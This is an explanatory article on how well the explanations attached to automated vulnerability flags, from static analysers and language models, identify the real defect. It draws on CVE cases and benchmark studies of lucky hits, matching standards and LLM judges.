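# Whether the explanations attached to automated vulnerability flags describe real defects

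## What an explained vulnerability flag claims

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to read or change data without permission, or to stop the program from working. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A misspelled menu label, for example, does not affect security. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

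Each entry in that catalogue is a CVE record, which covers one known vulnerability in one product and has an identifier such as CVE-2019-15026. The rules require a record to include the type or cause of the flaw, and recommend taking it from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. For example, CWE-416 is "use after free", in which a program gives a piece of memory back to the system and then keeps using it. A patch is the change to the code that removes the flaw.

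Static analysis tools look for vulnerabilities by examining a program's source code without running it. Many search for routes by which data can get from an untrusted source (a place where outside data enters, such as a web form) to a dangerous operation (such as a database query or a copy into memory) without an adequate check. Language models are now also used to read code and classify it as vulnerable or not. Both kinds of tool produce flags, which are automated verdicts that a piece of code is vulnerable. A flag is a false alarm if the code does not have the reported flaw.

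A flag usually comes with an explanation, which people act on. According to *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a tool usually detects a candidate flaw first, then someone establishes why and how an attacker could exploit it before anyone writes a patch or a test attack. A mistake about the cause at that second step leads to a faulty patch.

### The forms an explanation takes

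The simplest explanation is a fixed message attached to a rule. Semgrep, an open-source static analysis tool, has a rule against writing data directly into a web response, because an attacker's script could end up in a page that other people view. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* that Semgrep prints the same text for every match of that rule. Apart from the line it points to, the message contains nothing specific to the program being checked.

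A data-flow trace is more specific because it lists the lines where untrusted data enters, the lines it passes through and the line where it reaches the dangerous operation. Tools can store the trace in a standard file format so that a code editor can display it step by step. The reader still has to work out why the route is dangerous and what check is missing.

Language models can explain a flag in free text. Johnson and colleagues built an editor plugin that sends Semgrep's message, the code and the trace to GPT-4o and asks for the cause, the consequences and the remedy. Four experienced security trainers reviewed a sample of the explanations and rated every one good or better for freedom from invented content. But the researchers noticed that when Semgrep had raised a false alarm, the model's explanation still treated the finding as correct and implied a real vulnerability.

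Prose also makes it easy to miss a bad step, so Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, have the model fill in a structured record instead. The record has four blocks: the variables and memory operations involved, a trace of how each variable's state changes along each path, a judgement for each CWE type, and the verdict. In their example, a function evicts an entry from a cache. A stale comment beside a call to `cache_remove` suggests that the call disposes of the entry, but the call only deletes it from an index. The model relied on the comment and reported a use after free on the next line. The real one comes further down, where the code frees the entry and its name and then logs the name. The record puts the mistaken claim that `cache_remove` frees the entry on its own line, so a reader can check it against the function's body. Lu and colleagues use a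 much simpler structure, with a verdict and one field for the root cause.

### Six claims that can fail separately

An explanation in any form makes several claims about the program. The CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing*, a guide to writing descriptions for CVE records, provides a template with separate slots for such claims, including the type, component, root cause and impact. When checking an explanation, it helps to distinguish six claims: type, location, root cause, trigger path, preconditions and consequence.

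*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real vulnerabilities, includes a case that shows how they differ. The function `nntp_fetch_headers` requests memory from a helper function and stores the returned address in the variable `fc.messages`. If the requested amount is zero, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. `nntp_fetch_headers` then uses `fc.messages` without checking it. The patch adds two lines.

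The type claim here is "null pointer dereference", which means the program tries to use an empty address. A type claim is true if some possible run of the program contains the event that defines the type. Hu and colleagues define that event exactly for several memory errors. In their definitions, a block of memory is in one of three states: NULL, ALLOC or FREED. Allocating the block sets its state to ALLOC, releasing it sets the state to FREED, and every pointer to the block shares its state. Use after free is any access to a block in the FREED state, and double free is a second release in that state. A memory leak occurs when a block is still in the ALLOC state but no pointer in scope reaches it any longer.

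A location claim names a file, function or line, and it is true if the fault is there. Explanations often don't specify whether the location is where the error starts or where the program fails. In the example, the null pointer comes from one file and the program fails in another.

Type and location together are still not enough to identify a defect. The same function contains another null pointer dereference, involving a different variable, `nntp_data`, and Sun and colleagues point out that one line uses both variables. So an explanation could give the right type, function and even line, but describe a flaw that the patch did not fix.

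The two flaws differ in their root cause, which is the fault in the code whose correction removes the vulnerability. The claim is true if correcting that fault would make the failure impossible. Bojanova's *BF Software Security Concepts*, a set of definitions from the US standards institute NIST, models a vulnerability as a chain that starts with a bug and leads through intermediate errors to an exploitable one. Missing input validation may lead to an integer overflow (a number too large for its storage), then to a write past the end of a buffer, and finally to an attacker running code on the machine. Fixing the initial bug resolves the vulnerability, while fixing a later error usually only mitigates it. An explanation that mentions only the bad write describes a real error in the chain but omits the root cause.

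The trigger path is the sequence of steps by which an input reaches the faulty operation in a harmful state. For the null pointer, Sun and colleagues break it into three conditions: the helper returns null, `fc.messages` receives that value, and the code then uses `fc.messages`. The claim is true if a real run can follow those steps in order. Two lines can each complete the sequence, so two explanations may describe different paths and both be right.

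Preconditions are what must be true before the flagged code runs. Here the requested amount must be zero, because if the system runs out of memory, the helper ends the program instead of returning. Whether the amount can ever be zero depends on code and data outside the two functions, and explanations are often wrong about such questions.

The last claim is about the consequence, such as a crash, leaked data, or control of the machine. It is true if that harm follows from the defect in the program as people build and run it.

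### Correct, faithful, plausible

An explained vulnerability flag raises three questions: whether the code has a defect, whether the explanation describes that defect, and whether the stated reasoning produced the verdict. People confuse these questions, but evidence that answers one may not answer the others. Running a program under a memory-error detector can show that a bug exists, but, as Hu and colleagues observe, it does not test whether the reasoning offered for the bug is sound.

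An explanation is correct if its claims are true of the program. Lu and colleagues formalize the difference between a correct verdict and a correct explanation. The usual benchmark rewards a model for a high $P(Y \mid C)$, where $C$ is a piece of code and $Y$ is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. They replace this with $P(Y, R \mid C)$, where $R$ is a reasoning trace that identifies the root cause and how an attacker could trigger it. The model succeeds only if its verdict is right and its reasoning agrees with an expert account of the defect. When a model flags vulnerable code for the wrong reason, they count this as a missed vulnerability.

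An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasoning that produced the verdict. A model might recognise a well-known function from its training data, answer "vulnerable" on that basis, and compose a reason afterwards. That reason could be correct, but it would be unfaithful. If the model in the cache example did reason from the stale comment, its explanation was faithful but false. Johnson and colleagues use the word differently, calling an explanation faithful when it contains no invented content, which is closer to correctness. Most of what follows is about correctness, since a developer writing a patch needs to know the true defect, however the model arrived at it.

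An explanation's plausibility is how convincing its text is to a reader who does not open the code. Naming a function with a reputation for being unsafe makes it more plausible, and so does giving a neat chain of steps. An explanation can do both even when the program does not contain the flaw, so a false alarm can come with a readable explanation.

### The get_conn_text example

Lu and colleagues open with a function that is correctly flagged as vulnerable, but whose plausible explanation is wrong about nearly everything else. The function, `get_conn_text`, produces a readable description of a connection to a server. One branch handles UNIX sockets, which connect programs on the same machine and can have a file path as their address. That branch copies the path into a buffer with `strncpy`, a standard C function that copies text up to a given limit. Later the code assembles the final description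 with `sprintf`, which doesn't limit how much text it writes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the vulnerability to the unbounded `sprintf`. The actual fault is the `strncpy` call, which the explanation described as a partial mitigation and "good practice".

The program is almost certainly memcached, a widely used server that keeps data in memory for quick access. Lu and colleagues do not name it, but OSV's *CVE-2019-15026* (2019), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links the fix for this flaw to a memcached function with the same name. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-15026* (2019), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read.

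openSUSE's *File memcached-CVE-2019-15026.patch of Package memcached* applies the fix to an older version, where the same `strncpy` call is in `conn_to_str`. The programmer had set the copying limit to one byte less than the size of the destination buffer. This kept `strncpy` from writing past the end of the buffer, but the buffer is far larger than the source field that holds the path (4,096 bytes against 108 on Linux), so `strncpy` could read past the end of the field if the field contained no end-of-text marker. The patch sets the limit to the size of the source field, reduced if necessary to fit the destination, and changes no line containing `sprintf`.

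The model's favourable assessment was partly correct, which is probably why it is persuasive. Limiting a copy to the size of the destination is a normal defence against overflowing writes, but in this call the limit is the bug.

Suppose a developer trusts the explanation and makes the obvious repair, replacing `sprintf` with `snprintf`, which takes a size limit. A reviewer sees that a notoriously unsafe function is gone and closes the report. But the `strncpy` call still has a limit of 4,095 bytes for a 108-byte field, and the developer has read in the explanation that this line is fine.

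Even the official accounts of this flaw do not cover all six claims. The one-sentence description in NVD's *CVE-2019-15026 Detail*, the US government's entry, gives the type, the function and a precondition (UNIX sockets must be in use), but not the root cause. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-15026 memcached* (2019) adds the trigger, a query about the server's connection status. The accounts disagree about the consequence. Red Hat expects a low impact on confidentiality, because an attacker might see fragments of memory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-15026* (2019) rates the impact on confidentiality as none and the impact on availability as high. In a comment inside the patch, a programmer doubts that the extra reading causes any actual problem.

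The `get_conn_text` flag is a lucky hit, meaning a correct flag on vulnerable code whose explanation names the wrong defect. The table lists it with the other combinations of flag and explanation. The unusual combination is a wrong flag with a right explanation, where the verdict is "vulnerable" but the text correctly shows why the code is safe or raises some other sound concern. Lu and colleagues found 14 such cases among 400 outputs they checked by hand.

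| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag right** | The developer can fix the actual defect. | Lucky hit. The developer changes something else and the vulnerability stays. |
| **Flag wrong** | False alarm that the explanation itself can expose. Rare. | False alarm. The developer looks for a defect that is not there, or "fixes" working code. |

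## Comparing an explanation with a known defect

The most direct way to check an explanation is to use code with a well-understood defect. Researchers give a model the code from before developers fixed a vulnerability, then compare the model's explanation with a reference account, a trusted description of the real defect. They often also give the model the fixed code, which forms a patched pair with the old code, to see whether it stops reporting the flaw.

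### Building a reference account

A reference account usually starts from the CVE record, but the record is rarely enough, since its description may be a single sentence about what an attacker can achieve. The fix commit, the saved change that removed the flaw, shows which lines developers altered, and its message may give their reason. A bug report, called an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes how the failure first appeared. Developers' review comments on a proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request, can contain details about the cause that appear nowhere else.

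These sources can conflict. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that reports a write past the end of a buffer, although the patch and the output of a memory-error detector show a read.

Lu and colleagues merged three existing collections of vulnerabilities and removed test files, duplicates and very long samples, leaving 5,078 CVEs. For each one, they followed the links from the fix commit to the pull request and the issues, including any screenshots. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, then wrote a diagnosis from this material. It had to state the root cause as a short causal explanation connecting the triggering condition to the vulnerable operation. It also had to describe the fix, log any conflicts between the sources, and mark the case as unresolved if the evidence did not settle the cause.

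GPT-5 marked 94 cases as unresolved. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand, resolved 14 and dropped the other 80, which left 4,998 annotated CVEs. They also picked 100 resolved cases at random and identified the root causes without seeing GPT-5's answers. They agreed with GPT-5 in all 100, but the error rate could still be up to about 3%, or roughly 150 wrong explanations in the whole collection. Lu and colleagues tested models only on the 114 CVEs that people had verified (the 100 and the 14). Each has a vulnerable and a patched version, which makes 228 test samples.

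### Root cause chains

If a reference account is a paragraph of prose, whoever compares it with an explanation has to decide which details matter. In their benchmark, ChainVul, Sun and colleagues specify those details by writing each account as a root cause chain. The chain is a pair $(\Lambda, \Phi)$, where $\Lambda$ is a set of code statements and $\Phi$ is a set of conditions on them. $\Lambda$ contains key statements, which are necessary for the flaw to occur, and supporting statements, which only connect the key ones. The conditions cover the source (where the harmful value comes from), the propagation (how it travels) and the sink (where it causes the failure).

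In the `nntp_fetch_headers` example from the previous section, the three steps of the trigger path become the three conditions. The source is the helper's null pointer, the propagation is that pointer's assignment to `fc.messages`, and the sink is the use of `fc.messages` at either the line that checks an entry in the message list or the line that writes one.

The key statements are the helper's `return NULL` and the two lines that use `fc.messages`. The line that calls the helper is a supporting statement. The program reaches the first use of `fc.messages` only if the variable `rc` is zero, but it can reach the other use when `rc` is not zero. Sun and colleagues leave `rc` out of the conditions because the chain has to cover every run that can trigger the flaw.

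This detail helps distinguish the known flaw from the function's other null pointer flaw, in `nntp_data`. The two flaws share a line, but the null value in the second would come from `ctx->data`, not from the helper, and would never reach `fc.messages`. A report of the `nntp_data` flaw therefore satisfies none of the three conditions.

To build the chains, Sun and colleagues collected the pages that each CVE record links to, along with related issues, commits and pull requests, and had a model summarise them. Starting from the patched lines, a model then wrote queries for Joern, a static analysis tool that finds how pieces of code depend on each other. The model kept searching until the collected lines explained the flaw. It could stop at a standard function such as `calloc`, whose behaviour is well known, but had to include the body of a project's own helper function if the name did not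 make its behaviour clear. The researchers discarded any line that did not match the source file, since models sometimes invent code.

In 59.7% of the 1,000 samples, the chain led to code outside the blocks the patch changed. A reference account based on the patch alone would leave that code out. For `nntp_fetch_headers`, it would leave out the helper that returns the null pointer.

Three annotators checked 100 of the chains. They first marked the key statements without seeing the extracted chains, which contained 87.8% of the statements they marked. They then read the extracted conditions and judged them correct for 98 of the 100 vulnerabilities. The 98% is weaker evidence than Lu and colleagues' 100 out of 100, because approving a plausible account is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

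Sun and colleagues also had three different models extract chains for the same vulnerabilities. The models often chose different key statements. Their pairwise F1 scores, which would be 100% for identical sets, were between 68% and 74%. But when two of the researchers compared plain-language versions of the chains, the models agreed on the cause about 94 to 96% of the time. The conditions therefore seem more dependable than the exact list of key statements.

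Both collections favour well-documented flaws. Sun and colleagues lost more than a third of their candidates because at least one linked page was no longer available, and Lu and colleagues dropped cases with evidence that was too thin or contradictory. Results from these benchmarks may not apply to poorly documented flaws.

### Four matching standards

Researchers also have to decide how closely an explanation must match the reference account. Sun and colleagues found four standards in earlier benchmarks, based on existence, location, type and reasoning.

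Existence matching credits any flag on vulnerable code, regardless of the explanation. It never rejects a good explanation of the known flaw, but it also accepts every flag that lands on vulnerable code with a wrong explanation. The `nntp_data` report would pass, and so would the explanation that attributed the memcached flaw to `sprintf`.

Under location matching, a report has to point to the right file, function or line. This excludes reports about unrelated code, but the `nntp_data` report can pass even when it has to match the exact line. The standard can also reject a correct explanation. When the fault is a missing check, there may be no single line to point to. Someone who traces the null pointer to the helper's `return NULL` has found a real part of the causal chain, but in a file the patch didn't change.

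Type matching compares the CWE type the model assigned with the one on record. The `nntp_data` report passes again because both flaws are null pointer dereferences. A correct explanation fails if the two types differ.

Strict reasoning matching requires an explanation to follow the same steps as the reference account. The `nntp_data` report finally fails under this test, but so do some good explanations. One analyst might start at the helper and work forwards, while another starts at the failing line and works backwards. Both can be right, but a strict comparison accepts only the one that resembles the reference.

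Recent studies mostly use a looser form of reasoning matching that compares root causes but not the order of the argument. Lu and colleagues reject an explanation if it attributes the defect to the wrong variable, function, path or check, leaves out an essential causal link, or is too generic to connect to the code. They do not check every intermediate step, so an explanation with the right root cause can pass despite a mistake elsewhere, such as in a precondition.

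The choice of standard affects which explanations count as correct, even when the total barely changes. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, applied three standards to 400 outputs from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model correctly flagged 138 vulnerabilities. Only 16 of those flags had the right CWE type, even counting a direct parent or child of the recorded type as right. Nine of the 16 gave a cause unrelated to the real one, while about eight of the flags with the wrong type had the right cause. So 16 explanations pass on type and about 15 pass on root cause, but only seven pass on both.

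### Noisy CWE labels

Some of the disagreement between type and cause comes from the labels in the reference data. Many benchmarks take their CWE types from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue. Nong and colleagues built a tool to check these labels for 15,556 CVEs in open-source software. One model uses the advisory, the patch and the code to choose the best CWE type, without access to the NVD's label. If its choice differs from that label, another model assesses whether the NVD's label is defensible.

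The tool assigned the same type as the NVD for 49.70% of the CVEs. For another 31.37%, the types differed but the NVD's label was defensible, often because one type was broader than the other. The tool was wrong for 15.30%. The evidence contradicted the NVD's label for the remaining 3.63%, or 564 CVEs, and the researchers confirmed 434 of those by hand. The true number of wrong labels is probably somewhat higher, since the tool detected 84% of the known mislabels in a separate test.

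Outright errors are therefore uncommon, but exact type matching would reject many good explanations. For vulnerabilities that the NVD labels "use after free", the tool chose that exact type 21.81% of the time, yet the label was exact or defensible in 93.29% of cases. More than 16% of all assignments use CWE entries that CWE's maintainers discourage or prohibit for this purpose. One example is CWE-20, "improper input validation", which gives little idea of what is wrong with the code.

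CVE-2026-26014 is an example of a confirmed error. The software uses an encryption method that needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted with the same key. It picks nonces at random, so they can repeat, and an attacker who sees a repeat can recover an authentication key and forge messages. The NVD labels this CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which is a consequence of the root cause, CWE-323, reusing a nonce. A model that correctly identified nonce reuse would therefore be marked wrong if its answer were compared with the NVD's label.

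Li and colleagues accept parents and children of the recorded weakness type, which helps when a label is too broad or too narrow. This does little for real errors, because in 80.5% of the confirmed mislabels the right type belonged to a different family of weaknesses.

### How well model judges apply a reference account

Comparing root causes takes more judgement than comparing labels. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge 4,560 outputs. It compared the root cause in each explanation with the one in the reference account and labelled the pair a "match" or "mismatch". To test its accuracy, the researchers assessed 400 of the outputs by hand, 200 for each label. GPT-5 was wrong on 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, an average accuracy of 94.75%.

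Most of the judge's mistakes were therefore rejections of good explanations. At that error rate, about 250 of its 2,846 mismatch verdicts would be wrong, which makes the models look slightly worse than they are.

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), a study of a system that searches whole Python projects for vulnerabilities, reports similar agreement. Its judge, GPT-4.1, receives the CVE description, the commit message, the code change and the CWE label, and checks whether the explanation has the right vulnerability type, code elements, root cause and method of attack. Two security researchers assessed 50 cases from the same evidence. The judge agreed with one of them on 96% of the cases and with the other on 94%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 92%. By this measure the judge did about as well as a third person would have. With only 50 cases, though, the judge's true agreement rates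 could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. An error in the CWE label could also lead the judge to reject a correct explanation.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports the same 96%, also on 50 findings. Two doctoral students assessed the findings without seeing the judge's decisions. Both of the judge's mistakes were wrong rejections. The researchers then checked every finding that the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one wrong acceptance. This check is useful because a random sample of 50 can easily miss an error that inflates the results.

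Some judges make the opposite mistake and accept explanations that are wrong. Li and colleagues tested three judges on 400 explanations that Qwen3-4B wrote for vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, mostly when the explanation gave a vulnerability type similar to the real one but the reasoning was wrong. The other two judges, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, made five errors and one error respectively.

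A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the share of explanations that are correct. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B found the right cause in only about 9% of vulnerable samples. A judge that rejected every explanation would have been right about 91% of the time, which is higher than GPT-4.1 mini's 85%.

The results for ChainVul are much lower. Sun and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human assessments of 400 reports by four models. They also calculated the accuracy of accepting every report, which equals the share of reports that really match. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the accuracy of rejecting every report, which the table adds for comparison.

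| Model that wrote the reports | Accept every report | Reject every report | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without extended reasoning | 56% | 44% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 65% | 73% |

The judge beats accepting everything by 10 to 38 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-27B, though, it is only 8 points better than rejecting everything.

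One likely reason for the gap between the studies is that the ChainVul judge has more to check. Lu and colleagues' judge compares two short statements of a root cause. The ChainVul judge has to confirm that a report cites every key statement and satisfies every condition, and it rejects the report if any check fails. The `nntp_fetch_headers` chain has three key statements and three conditions. If a judge got each of the six checks right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would accept a perfect report only about 74% of the time.

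The matching rule may also reject good reports. Either use of `fc.messages` is enough to crash the program, and the sink condition allows for both. But the rule requires a report to cite every key statement, and both lines are key statements. Taken literally, it rejects a report that correctly traces the null pointer to only one of them.

The reference accounts also differ. Lu and colleagues tested models only on accounts that people had verified, while ChainVul's automatically extracted chains lack about 12% of the key statements. Matching an explanation to a reference is too easy if the reference omits a key statement and too hard if it includes an unnecessary one. None of these studies tried another study's judging method on its own explanations, so it is unclear how much each difference affects the results.

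The ChainVul judge may still be good enough for ranking models. When Sun and colleagues replaced its decisions with human ones on 100 samples, the four models stayed in the same order. The judge is less suitable for estimating what share of a model's explanations are right. GPT-5.5 also judged its own reports in this test. Sun and Meng avoided this by choosing a judge that they were not also testing.

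### When an explanation describes a different real flaw

Comparing explanations with a single known defect can cause a correct explanation to be marked wrong. Code often has more than one flaw, and a model may describe a real one that is not in the reference account. For example, if `ctx->data` can be null when `nntp_fetch_headers` runs, the `nntp_data` report is true even though it doesn't match the reference account.

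All four studies in the table below give no credit to an explanation of vulnerable code that describes a flaw other than the known one. They differ in how they score a model that reports a different flaw in the patched version.

| Study | Different flaw reported in vulnerable code | Different flaw reported in patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Missed vulnerability | Correct answer |
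| Li and colleagues | Missed vulnerability | Correct answer |
| Sun and colleagues | Missed vulnerability, unless another report matches | Ignored, so a correct answer unless another report matches |
| Sun and Meng | Correct flag with inaccurate reasoning, i.e. a lucky hit | False alarm |

Researchers have good reason to accept an explanation of vulnerable code only if it describes the known defect. A developer who adds a check for `nntp_data` has not fixed the flaw in `fc.messages`. And if researchers accepted any plausible alternative, they would also accept well-written descriptions of flaws that don't exist, unless they verified each one. But an explanation that doesn't match the known defect may still be true. Apart from errors by the judge, the share of mismatches is therefore an upper limit on the share of explanations that are false.

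Neither approach is fully satisfactory for patched code. The fix for `nntp_fetch_headers` does not change `nntp_data`, so a model could reasonably repeat its report about `nntp_data`. Sun and Meng would count the repeated report as a false alarm even if the flaw is real, a limitation they acknowledge. Under the other three rules, the report would not count against the model, but neither would a report of an invented flaw, as long as it differed from the one the patch fixed. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe their precision figures (the share of flags that are correct) as an upper bound.

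## How often correct flags carry wrong explanations, and what goes wrong

Researchers who have a reference account and a matching standard can count how many correct flags come with a wrong explanation, but their results differ widely. In one study of models from late 2025, between 26% and 55% of the correct flags on vulnerable code had wrong explanations. In other studies, human graders gave top marks to more than 90% of the explanations. Much of the difference comes from the information the models had beforehand and what the graders counted as correct.

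### Measuring lucky hits

Sun and Meng define the lucky hit rate as the share of flags on vulnerable code whose explanation is wrong:

$$\text{lucky hit rate} = \frac{\text{flags on vulnerable code with a wrong explanation}}{\text{all flags on vulnerable code}}$$

The DREA system pairs a model that hypothesizes a possible flaw with one that searches the project's files for evidence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first model, DREA flagged 80 of 100 vulnerable Python functions. The model judge accepted 36 of the explanations and rejected 44, so the lucky hit rate was 55%.

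In this test, DREA flagged 80% of the vulnerable functions (its recall), but it both flagged and correctly explained only 36%. For another 44%, a developer would get a correct warning with the wrong cause.

Lu and colleagues build this distinction into recall itself. Their reasoning-adjusted recall counts a flaw as found only if the explanation matches the reference account. A simple formula connects the two measures:

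$$\text{adjusted recall} = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{lucky hit rate})$$

For DeepSeek-V3.2, this gives 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36.

They make a similar change to F1, a score that combines recall with precision and is low if either of them is low. Let $M$ be the number of vulnerable functions with a matching explanation, $U$ the number of other vulnerable functions, and $F$ the number of false alarms. Then:

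$$\text{adjusted F1} = \frac{2M}{2M + U + F}$$

In the DREA example, $M$ is 36 and $U$ is 64. DREA also flagged 45 of the 100 patched functions, which gives an ordinary F1 of 71%. The adjusted F1 depends on how many of those 45 flags are false alarms, since Lu and colleagues don't count a flag on patched code as a false alarm if it describes a different flaw. If all 45 are false alarms, the adjusted F1 is 40%. If none are, it is 53%.

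Adjusted precision, $M/(M+F)$, is easy to misread because it treats lucky hits as missed vulnerabilities, which removes them from the calculation. In this example it is 36 out of 81, or 44%, if $F$ includes all 45 flags on patched code. But a developer would receive 125 flags, and only 36 of them (29%) would correctly explain the known flaw.

### How common wrong explanations are

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, scored answers and reasoning separately for eight models and found correct answers with wrong reasons. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err Is Machine*, read 300 responses from 14 models and found no error in 44% of them. Half of the responses that discussed a bounds check or a null check got the check wrong. Both studies tested much older models, so these figures are now mainly of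 historical interest.

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ranged from small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers gave each model the code and the functions around it. In a second prompt, they also gave the CWE type and asked whether the code had a flaw of that type.

Across both prompts, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) had wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% when the prompt left out the vulnerability type and 26.1% when the prompt included it. Correcting for the judge's known error rates would lower the overall figure to about 29%.

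The 30.3% figure includes correct "not vulnerable" verdicts on patched code, so it is not a lucky hit rate. Ten models and 114 vulnerable samples produce only 1,140 outputs about vulnerable code for each prompt, but the models gave 1,172 correct verdicts with one prompt and 1,222 with the other. Some of the 725 wrong reasons may also belong to the correct verdicts on patched code, so the true lucky hit rate could be higher or lower than 30.3%.

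The share of lucky hits was far higher for at least one model. Without the type, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples, but its adjusted recall was below 10%. By the formula above, more than 87% of its correct flags were lucky hits.

The stronger models also gave wrong reasoning. Grok 4 did so for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts (30.5%) when it was not given the vulnerability type. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had ordinary F1 scores of about 60 to 65%, but their adjusted scores ranged from about 29% to 50%. Overall, the ten models' verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time, and guessing would score 50%, so many of the correct verdicts were bound to have poor reasons.

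Supplying the flaw type helped with some flaws much more than others. For null pointer dereferences, the share of all outputs with wrong reasoning fell from 72.5% to 52%. For out-of-bounds writes, it hardly changed, from 61.9% to 60.9%. A model can still fail to identify the cause of a bad write when given the flaw type.

Newer models probably do better. On a separate set of 114 code samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an adjusted F1 of about 70% with a simple prompt. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can search a project for relevant code, and these scored 78% and 81%. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the tests differed, and an F1 score does not show how many of the remaining errors were correct flags with wrong explanations.

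Sun and Meng report lucky hits directly. They tested three models from late 2025, first with only the flagged function and then with access to the whole project through DREA.

| Model | Code available | Functions flagged, out of 100 | Correctly explained | Lucky hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Project | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function | 54 | 29 | 46% |
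| GLM-4.7 | Project | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Project | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Every model correctly explained more flaws when it had access to the project, but none had a clearly lower lucky hit rate. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 41% to 55%. Sun and Meng suggest that the extra flags involve harder flaws, which are also harder to explain. Alternatively, the model may simply have become more likely to flag code, since it also flagged more of the patched functions (45% instead of 32%).

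The table also shows that recall can be misleading about which model is more useful. With access to the project, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 27 more vulnerable functions than GPT-5.2, but each model correctly explained 36. A developer would get 44 wrong explanations of vulnerable code from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 17 from GPT-5.2.

These rates are imprecise. GPT-5.2's 32% is based on 53 flags, so the true rate could plausibly be between 21% and 45%. The judge also rejected explanations that described a different but plausible flaw, and some of those flaws may be real.

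### Why some studies report much higher marks

Human graders were more favourable in three other studies, but two of those studies did not test whether a model can find the cause of a flaw.

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, GPT-4o received most of the diagnosis in advance, because Semgrep had already supplied the type of flaw and the exact line. The researchers chose examples of three common vulnerability types from a Java test suite. Four security trainers rated 90% of the explanations good or very good for accuracy.

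They count an explanation as accurate if it captures the original warning and the meaning of the code. So if Semgrep raises a false alarm, GPT-4o can score well by restating it clearly. The 90% figure measures how well the model puts an existing finding into words.

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher marks for GPT-5.4. In its system, VulnLens, GPT-5.4 describes each function from seven angles, such as how data moves and where the code accesses memory. A separately trained classifier then decides whether the function is vulnerable. GPT-5.4 isn't given the answer, and its instructions forbid words such as "vulnerable" and "safe".

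Two reviewers checked 210 of these descriptions, covering 30 functions. One rated 205 fully correct and the other 209. Both rated the rest partly correct. A description counted as correct if the visible code supported it. The descriptions did not claim that the code had a defect, so they could not name the wrong defect.

Trad and colleagues give the example of a function from QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware. The function reads a value from an array and moves the index forward by one without checking that the index is still inside the array. GPT-5.4's description correctly noted that no visible check limits the index. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the code alone and asked for a verdict, it classified the function as not vulnerable.

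The same thing happened on a larger scale. GPT-5.4 flagged 45.5% of the vulnerable functions in the test set when it saw the code alone, and 39.8% when it also received its own descriptions of what the code does. A model can evidently describe code and still fail to recognise the flaw.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave four low-cost models vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python and tested whether they could diagnose the flaw without being told what it was. One practitioner graded the explanations of 251 functions against CVE data, using a scale from 0 to 2 for correctness and another for completeness. Full marks for correctness required the right type, location and root cause. Full marks for completeness also required a way to exploit the flaw or a suggested repair.

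Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks on both scales for 235 of the 251 functions, or 93.6%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest share, at 82%, mainly because its explanations were less complete. On correctness alone, the four models got full marks between 91% and 97% of the time.

| Study | What the model knew | What the graders assessed | Graders | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Code and context, plus the type in one prompt | Reasons for verdicts on vulnerable and patched code | GPT-5 | Same root cause as the reference account | Right reasoning for 70% of correct verdicts |
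| Sun and Meng | Function or whole project | Correct flags on vulnerable code | GPT-4.1 | Same type, code elements, cause and attack | 45–74% correct |
| Lira and colleagues | Function | Explanations of vulnerable functions | One practitioner | Same type, location and cause as the CVE data | 91–97% with full marks for correctness |
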